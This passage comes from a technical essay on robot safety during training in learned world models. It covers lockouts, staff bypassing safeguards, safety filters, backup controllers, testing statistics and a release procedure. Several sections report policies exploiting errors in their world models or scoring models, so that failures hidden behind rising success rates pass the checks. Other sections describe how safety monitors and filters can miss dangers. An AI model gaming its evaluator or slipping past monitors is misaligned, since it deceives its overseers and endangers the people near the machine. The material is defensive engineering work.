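None of these studies coded whether a robot was simulating, planning or training when it moved. Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it was mobile and whether maintenance was under way. Suresh and colleagues recorded mobility, collaboration with people, cages and power. OSHA's severe injury reports include a written account, but an employer would mention simulation, planning or training only if they knew about it and thought it worth including. An employer who saw an idle arm swing round and break someone's wrist would probably report only the movement and the injury.

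The rate of injuries from movement during rehearsal is therefore unknown. The studies' data also end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, when few workplaces probably had robots that trained on a world model, so finding no such injuries in those records would be almost no evidence that the rate is low.

Even a careful search of new records would yield an injury rate only if we also knew how many hours robots had spent rehearsing. If there were no injuries in 100,000 hours, the rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as 300 times the 10⁻⁷ per hour assumed earlier for a complete lockout.

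Record-keeping is improving in other ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* describes revised injury codes for 2023 onwards, which came too late for any of these studies to use. OSHA has applied standard codes to the written accounts in employers' injury records, starting with data for 2023, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* argues that a standard classification for robot injuries would make cases easier to find.

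A code for robots would end the reliance on keywords, but it would not identify rehearsal. For that, an injury form would need to ask:

- what mode the robot was in, and when that mode last changed
- whether a lockout should have been on, and whether the drives had torque
- which program sent the command
- whether anyone had bypassed a safeguard.

The person filling in the form could answer most of these questions from the robot's log, if the robot keeps one. The answers would also help distinguish a lockout that failed from one that somebody had disabled.

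### A lockout that people have little reason to bypass

Bypassing lockouts could easily matter more than random failures. The earlier estimate for 10,000 robots assumed 29,200 stray commands a year, of which about 0.035 a year would get past working lockouts. If staff had bypassed 1 percent of the lockouts and nobody noticed, about 292 of those commands would move a robot each year. The 1 percent figure is invented, but DGUV's respondents thought that 10 percent of machines had permanently bypassed safeguards.

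The surveys suggest that people are less likely to bypass a lockout if it doesn't slow them down. In the second survey, 45 percent of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, but only 15 percent reported this for devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the gap to people finding such devices less of a hindrance. Movable guards may also be easier to defeat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindrance, but it fits the reasons people gave.

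A lockout that engages automatically when training starts therefore has a good chance of staying in use. Nobody has to remember it or spend time on it, and a robot that trains overnight isn't needed for other work. Staff would have a small reason to skip a lockout that they had to apply by hand at the end of every shift.

The saving disappears if ending the lockout takes too long. In the earlier example of 60 arms, the morning checks kept the last arm idle for an extra half hour. Since time was the most common reason for bypassing, staff are more likely to bypass the reset button and the gate switch than the torque-off circuit. They could save time without bypassing anything if one person could see several cells from each reset button, or if different people reset different rows.

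Automatic engagement doesn't help with troubleshooting, the task that respondents most often linked to bypassing. An engineer may want to find out why a training run keeps stopping, or try a half-trained policy on the real arm. The drone user who disabled the lockdown flag to test real flaps had a similar motive. The robot needs a mode for this work, such as manual reduced speed with rehearsal paused. When inspectors asked what should change, more than 8 percent of the operators in the first survey asked for a new operating mode.

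A bypass left over from the day would also defeat an automatic lockout at night. Suppose a technician looking for a fault connects a wire that holds the torque-off input at 24 volts, then forgets to remove it. At 22:00 the safety controller switches off its signal, but the wire keeps torque available. If training can start only after every drive reports torque off, it won't run until somebody finds and removes the wire. The owner then loses a night's training by bypassing the lockout instead of saving time. Someone could still fake the drives' reports, but that takes more effort, and the small-movement test described earlier would expose it.

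Managers can undermine a lockout by tolerating bypassing. In the second survey, respondents who knew of managers doing so estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 percent where managers did not. This is only a correlation, but a manager who wants an arm available at 03:00 for an urgent order has an obvious reason to have its lockout disabled. The design should therefore let a trained person on site end rehearsal early, with the usual check and reset. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* offers a web application that rates the incentive to bypass a safeguard. A designer could use it to look for other such reasons before installing the lockout.

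## What happens when a policy trained in imagination runs on a real robot

Even if nobody bypasses the lockout, it has to end before the robot can work, and any bad movement the policy learned during it can then injure somebody. The policy's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because training favours mistakes that the world model scores as successes.

### Why training finds a world model's errors

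A movement can score well in a world model because it would work on the real robot or because the model is wrong about it. The training algorithm uses only the score, so it reinforces the movement either way.

Searching through more movements makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 ways of grasping a box would work equally well, and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores are right on average, but the highest will be about 0.32 too high. With ten grasps, the excess would be about 0.15, and with a million, about 0.49. The error is harmless here because every grasp works, but it becomes dangerous when the grasp with the inflated score would fling the box across the room.

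Real errors are less random than this. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. A world model of this kind compresses the camera image, predicts the next compressed state and turns that back into an image, so an error in compression affects the other two steps. According to *WoVR* (2026), a policy can exploit the errors that accumulate over a rollout.

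In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often world models predict success for actions that fail. They altered the later actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too soon, then carried out the altered sequences to see which ones failed. In simulation, a model trained on the standard data rated 80 percent of 484 failing sequences as likely successes. On a real Franka arm moving a cup, a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted a success-like outcome for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

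Adding the failures to the training data reduced the 27 to 10. In simulation, it cut the 80 percent to an average of 38 percent over four training runs, but one of those models wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful sequences, up from 31 percent. On a different set of simulated tasks, the models rated only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but they also rated about 99 percent of successes as failures, so their low error rate on failures does not show that they can recognize danger.

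### What happened on real robots

When Li and colleagues set λ, the weight of their penalty on uncertain predictions, to 0.2, their walking robots collided with things despite high imagined rewards. At 2.0, the robots stood still or barely moved, and at 1.0 they walked well. Anyone who chose a policy by its imagined reward could have picked one that collided, and could not have seen the mistake while a lockout kept the robot still.

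More real data did not always help. With a million simulated steps and no real ones, the policy scored 0.82 on the real four-legged robot. Replacing 200,000 of the simulated steps with real ones raised the score to 0.91, but replacing 600,000 lowered it to 0.59. The policy that had collected the real data scored 0.79. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few risky situations, such as failures, for the model to learn from.

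Xu and colleagues' model improved because somebody had run failing actions on a real arm, which is a problem for anyone who wants a robot to learn about danger while parked. Those actions have to happen with the lockout off, people out of reach, and objects that can safely break.

Learning in imagination usually makes robots better at their tasks. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on four tasks. Training in a world model that imperfectly matched the robot raised the average success rate by 8 percentage points, and training in a corrected model raised it by 20. But a robot that succeeds more often can also fail in a new way that the success rate doesn't show.

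*CriticHack* (2026) reports that when a learned model scored a robot's attempts from camera images during training, wrong-object failures rose alongside successes, both in simulation and on a physical robot. In an invented example, a policy told to open the middle drawer starts by opening it in 50 percent of attempts, a wrong drawer in 5 percent, and no drawer in the rest. After training, it opens the middle drawer in 70 percent and a wrong one in 25 percent. Both of the usual checks can pass, because the success rate has improved and the scoring model may still distinguish most successes from failures. Opening the wrong drawer rarely hurts anyone, but a policy that drops fewer boxes and hits more people could pass the same checks.

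In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested MoDem, a planning method that had worked well in simulation, on a real robot arm pushing a block up a slope. MoDem learned from ten human demonstrations, then used its world model to choose actions while the robot worked. The arm pressed so hard that it triggered a safety fault within its first two episodes of exploration.

The team had already set fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque, but found such limits hard to tune because tight ones can prevent the robot from doing its task and loose ones allow unsafe actions. The underlying problem was that MoDem considered actions from the robot's whole range, while its world model had learned only from movements close to the demonstrations.

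Their revised method, MoDem-V2, began with actions close to the demonstrations and gradually handed control to the planner. It also penalized plans when several value estimates disagreed. In simulation, it generally caused far fewer violations but did not eliminate them. The team defined a violation as exceeding the manufacturer's torque limits or pressing with more than 100 newtons. On the real arm, it learned four tasks and outperformed the policy copied from the demonstrations within about two hours of practice.

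### How a safety filter works

One common kind of safety filter relies on a value V, which measures how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable. The calculation works backwards from the future:

V(now) = the smaller of the current safety margin and the best V that any action can lead to

Suppose an arm is reaching past a vase, and its current margin is 0.6. Pulling back would lead to a V of 0.3, and continuing would lead to −0.2. The current V is therefore 0.3, so the robot can still avoid knocking the vase over, but only if it pulls back. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would block the reach and run a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest V.

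Engineers can calculate V from equations for a simple machine, but for a robot that works from camera images, they usually have to learn V, the margin and the fallback inside a world model. The filter can then make the same errors it is meant to catch. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a model that predicts a car about to enter an unfamiliar danger zone will jump to a safe place instead. A filter that used this prediction would let the car continue.

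One remedy is to train several networks to predict the next state and have the filter treat strong disagreement among them as a failure in itself. The filter then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, the unfiltered policy failed 41 percent of the time. A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced this to 30 percent, and the new filter reduced it to 20 percent but left 8 percent of attempts unfinished, compared with 1 percent for the policy alone.

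Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded failures in which a real Franka arm had toppled a Jenga tower. The new filter prevented more collapses than the one that ignored uncertainty. They acknowledge that the new filter cannot guarantee zero failures.

Networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed. Their filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. When recent errors are large, it checks a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest V among them.

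The experiment tested four filters on a Franka arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A run failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. For each filter and each of three conditions, the experiment replayed 20 movements that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | What the team changed | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | All four filters prevented a significant number |
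| Disturbed | The arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan | Cao and Bansal's filter and Seo and colleagues' filter still prevented many, while the other two prevented few |
| Delayed | The world model received camera images ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second | Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many as the next best |

The delayed condition is the most relevant to a robot leaving rehearsal, because the robot's software may briefly hold old images. The results are promising, but each group had only 20 movements, so a filter that prevented all 20 failures could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The movements were also recordings, so they could not change in response to the filter as a live policy's movements would.

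Neither team tested what happens when the policy and the filter learn from the same world model. Cao and Bansal's simulated arm, for instance, had learned from demonstrations. If a policy trains all night in one model, it may settle on movements that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, and a filter built on that model could approve them. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a model is useful for evaluating a system only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. A filter for a robot that trains in imagination should therefore have its own model and, preferably, its own data and sensors.

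*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses the policy's own video predictions but learned to judge risk from about 25,000 short movements carried out in a simulator or on a real robot. If the filter predicts danger, the robot backs away a limited distance and tries again. In 60 deliberately hazardous trials on a real arm, the filter reduced the number of hazards from 43 to 6. That is a large improvement, but one hazard in ten trials is still far too many for an arm working beside people.

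### A simple controller in reserve

The two-controller design is older than these filters and doesn't depend on a learned model. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple, verified one serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s and called it Simplex. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers could fall back on simpler control laws based on those of the 747.

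The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a joint must not pass a certain angle. It is moving towards that angle at 1.5 radians per second, it can speed up or brake at 10 radians per second squared, and the monitor checks it every 0.02 seconds. In the worst case, the policy accelerates the joint at full power until the next check:

speed at the next check = 1.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.7 radians per second

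angle covered by then = 1.6 × 0.02 = 0.032 radians

angle needed to brake = 1.7² ÷ (2 × 10) ≈ 0.145 radians

The monitor must switch as soon as the joint is within about 0.18 radians of the limit. This holds for any policy, including one trained overnight on a faulty world model, because that distance is calculated for the worst command the policy could send.

The proof depends on the values it assumes. If a heavy box halves the available braking, the joint needs about 0.32 radians to stop and overshoots the limit by 0.14 radians, or 14 cm at the end of a one-metre arm. The monitor also needs an accurate joint sensor, and it must run where the training software can't change it.

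The design works best when a simple controller can make the robot safe. An arm in open space can usually brake, but a humanoid in mid-step has no simple option. The monitor must also be able to measure the danger. It can easily enforce a joint limit, but it needs a sensor that detects hands to protect a hand on the edge of the bin.

| Protection | What its designers can prove | What the proof assumes about the model | What it assumes about the sensors |
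|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | The machine stays within stated limits, whatever the policy commands | The equations cover the worst load, braking and delay | Measurements stay within a known error |
| Seo and colleagues' filter | It rarely mistakes familiar movements for unfamiliar ones | New runs resemble the calibration runs | No unknown disturbances or visual distractions |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | A limit on how often prediction errors exceed the filter's allowance | New runs resemble the calibration runs, including any recovery movements | The camera images reveal the error |

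The proofs for the two learned filters are much weaker than the proof for two controllers. Seo and colleagues' proof limits false alarms but not missed dangers. With the settings Cao and Bansal used on the real arm, their theorem guarantees with at least 75 percent probability that the fraction of steps where errors exceed the allowance is at most 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a 20-second run of 300 steps, that limit is about 51 percent. The filter did much better than this in the experiment, so the evidence for its safety comes mainly from the experiment, with little added by the theorem.

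### How much testing would be enough

If a robot has a constant rate r of dangerous failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours requires 3 million hours of operation without one, or about 340 years of continuous running. One dangerous failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

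A fleet accumulates hours faster. The table assumes that each arm works 16 hours a day and has no dangerous failures.

| Testing | Hours | Upper limit on the failure rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One arm for a day | 16 | 0.19 |
| One arm for a year | 5,840 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 arms for a day | 16,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 arms for a year | 5.84 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A thousand arms could meet the target within a year if they all ran the same policy throughout. If they retrain every night, each policy has only one day of evidence, and the limit is nearly 200 times too high. Yesterday's record doesn't automatically apply to today's policy, because training can change its behaviour in situations that nobody has rechecked.

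The record is evidence about the training process. If a fleet releases 365 policies in a year and none causes a dangerous failure on its first day, then, at 95 percent confidence, the chance that the next policy causes one is below about 0.8 percent. This assumes that the next night's training resembles the earlier ones, so an owner who changes the world model or the scoring has to restart the count.

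Hours of imagined practice can't replace testing on the real robot, because an imagined rollout can't reveal a danger that the world model fails to predict. *Physical AI* therefore recommends independent physical evaluation rather than relying on scores from imagined rollouts alone.

Physical tests are still worth doing because they find common faults. Eight hours of testing would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once an hour, but would have about a 92 percent chance of missing one that occurs once in 100 hours. To guard against rare dangers, the owner has to rely on parts that training doesn't change, such as a speed limit in the safety controller.

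### What verification can cover in 2026

Verification programs can prove some facts about a neural network without testing each input, by calculating the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. For example, suppose one unit in a network computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The program does this for every layer. If the final range is within the permitted limits, the network's output stays within them for every input in the starting range. If the final range is too wide, the program can split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

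Programs that verify neural networks have become very good at the problems that researchers set for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

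The problems closest to robot safety involve networks much smaller than a modern robot policy. In one set, the program must prove that, for every state within stated bounds, a safety certificate never accepts a dangerous state and the machine never leaves the accepted states. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the machine's state. By comparison, Li and colleagues' world model describes a four-legged robot with 45 numbers and a humanoid with 96, before adding camera images or people.

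The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties concern small changes to particular images. In another set, the network must recognize objects in a room when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving that it does so doesn't cover someone walking into view. "Never hit a person" is also hard to state as a range of pixel values, so a faster program alone would not be enough.

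A proof about a controller's behaviour also depends on how the proof describes the machine. One set of problems uses a small network to approximate how a drone moves. If that approximation is wrong, the real drone can crash even when the proof is correct. The programs can also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Verification suits a robot that retrains often because a computer can repeat the proof for each new version. The organizers allowed a total of about 18 minutes for the 12 safety-certificate problems, so an owner could use a small learned controller for a critical job, such as braking, and verify it every morning. The large policy that picks objects would remain unverified, and other parts would enforce limits on it.

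### Releasing a new policy

A release procedure can't prove that a policy is safe, but it can catch common faults and limit the harm from the rest. For the warehouse arm, it could have six steps:

1. **Freeze the policy.** Stop the training and save the policy together with the filter, its thresholds and the camera settings. A loader program that the training software can't alter then computes a code from the files, and any later change produces a different code. If the filter adapts while the robot works, as Cao and Bansal's does, freeze its rules and the largest allowance it can make.

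2. **Test it with the arm still locked out.** Run the policy on recorded images, including those from every past failure, and in a simulator that played no part in its training. Compare it with the old policy and count each kind of failure separately, so that a higher success rate can't hide a new danger. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking that a learned simulator ranks policies in the same order as reality does. If the simulator has previously preferred policies that did worse on the real arm, its approval is worth little.

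3. **Clear everything left over from rehearsal.** This includes queued commands, joint targets and stored button presses. It also includes the software's memory of recent events. Li and colleagues' world model, for example, uses the last 32 observations, which cover 0.64 seconds. A planner or filter with a similar memory should fill it with real observations before it controls anything, or its first decisions will depend on an imagined scene.

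4. **Measure the arm's position again.** Read the joint sensors and check them against the known angles of the cradle, since a record that changed during rehearsal may be as wrong as a machine tool's display after machine lock. Then use fresh camera images to find the bin, which a cleaner may have moved.

5. **Start at low speed and force.** If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, it carries about 11 joules at 1.5 metres per second but only 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Raise the limits in stages, with people out of reach. Lancaster and colleagues' gradual handover suggests a further precaution, which is to give the new policy a few picks at first and leave the rest to the old one.

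6. **Keep a way back.** Store the last approved policy with its matching settings, and rehearse loading it. Decide in advance what will trigger a return, such as any contact above the force limit, so that nobody has to argue about it during a busy shift.

The slow start has a drawback, because a policy that learned at full speed may behave differently when the arm lags behind its commands. Cao and Bansal found that changing the time step in their simulated tests produced systematic prediction errors. A fault at low speed may therefore disappear at full speed. A clean slow run also doesn't show that a faster one will be safe, so each increase in speed needs its own test.

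A lockout can enforce only part of this procedure. The safety controller can keep the lockout on until certain conditions are met.

| Step | What the safety controller can require | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The loader reports the code of the version that a person approved | Whether the approved policy is good |
| Test | Someone has signed off the tests for that version | Whether the tests covered the right situations |
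| Clear | Each joint's target matches its measured angle, and no motion commands are arriving | Whether an old plan remains elsewhere in the software |
| Measure | The joint sensors and the cradle switch agree | Whether the software has the right position for the bin |
| Start slowly | Speed and force limits are active before torque returns | Whether a slow movement could still trap a hand |
| Go back | The arm stops and locks after a breach, and only an approved version can follow | Whether the old policy still suits the work |

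The first four steps happen while the arm has no torque, so a lockout protects people even if staff make a mistake in one of them. The fifth step needs live motors, and from then on people depend on the limits, the filter and their distance from the arm. If the new policy breaches a limit while the arm is moving, the safety controller should normally slow the arm before removing torque. Loading the old policy then counts as another release, so staff have to repeat the third, fourth and fifth steps.
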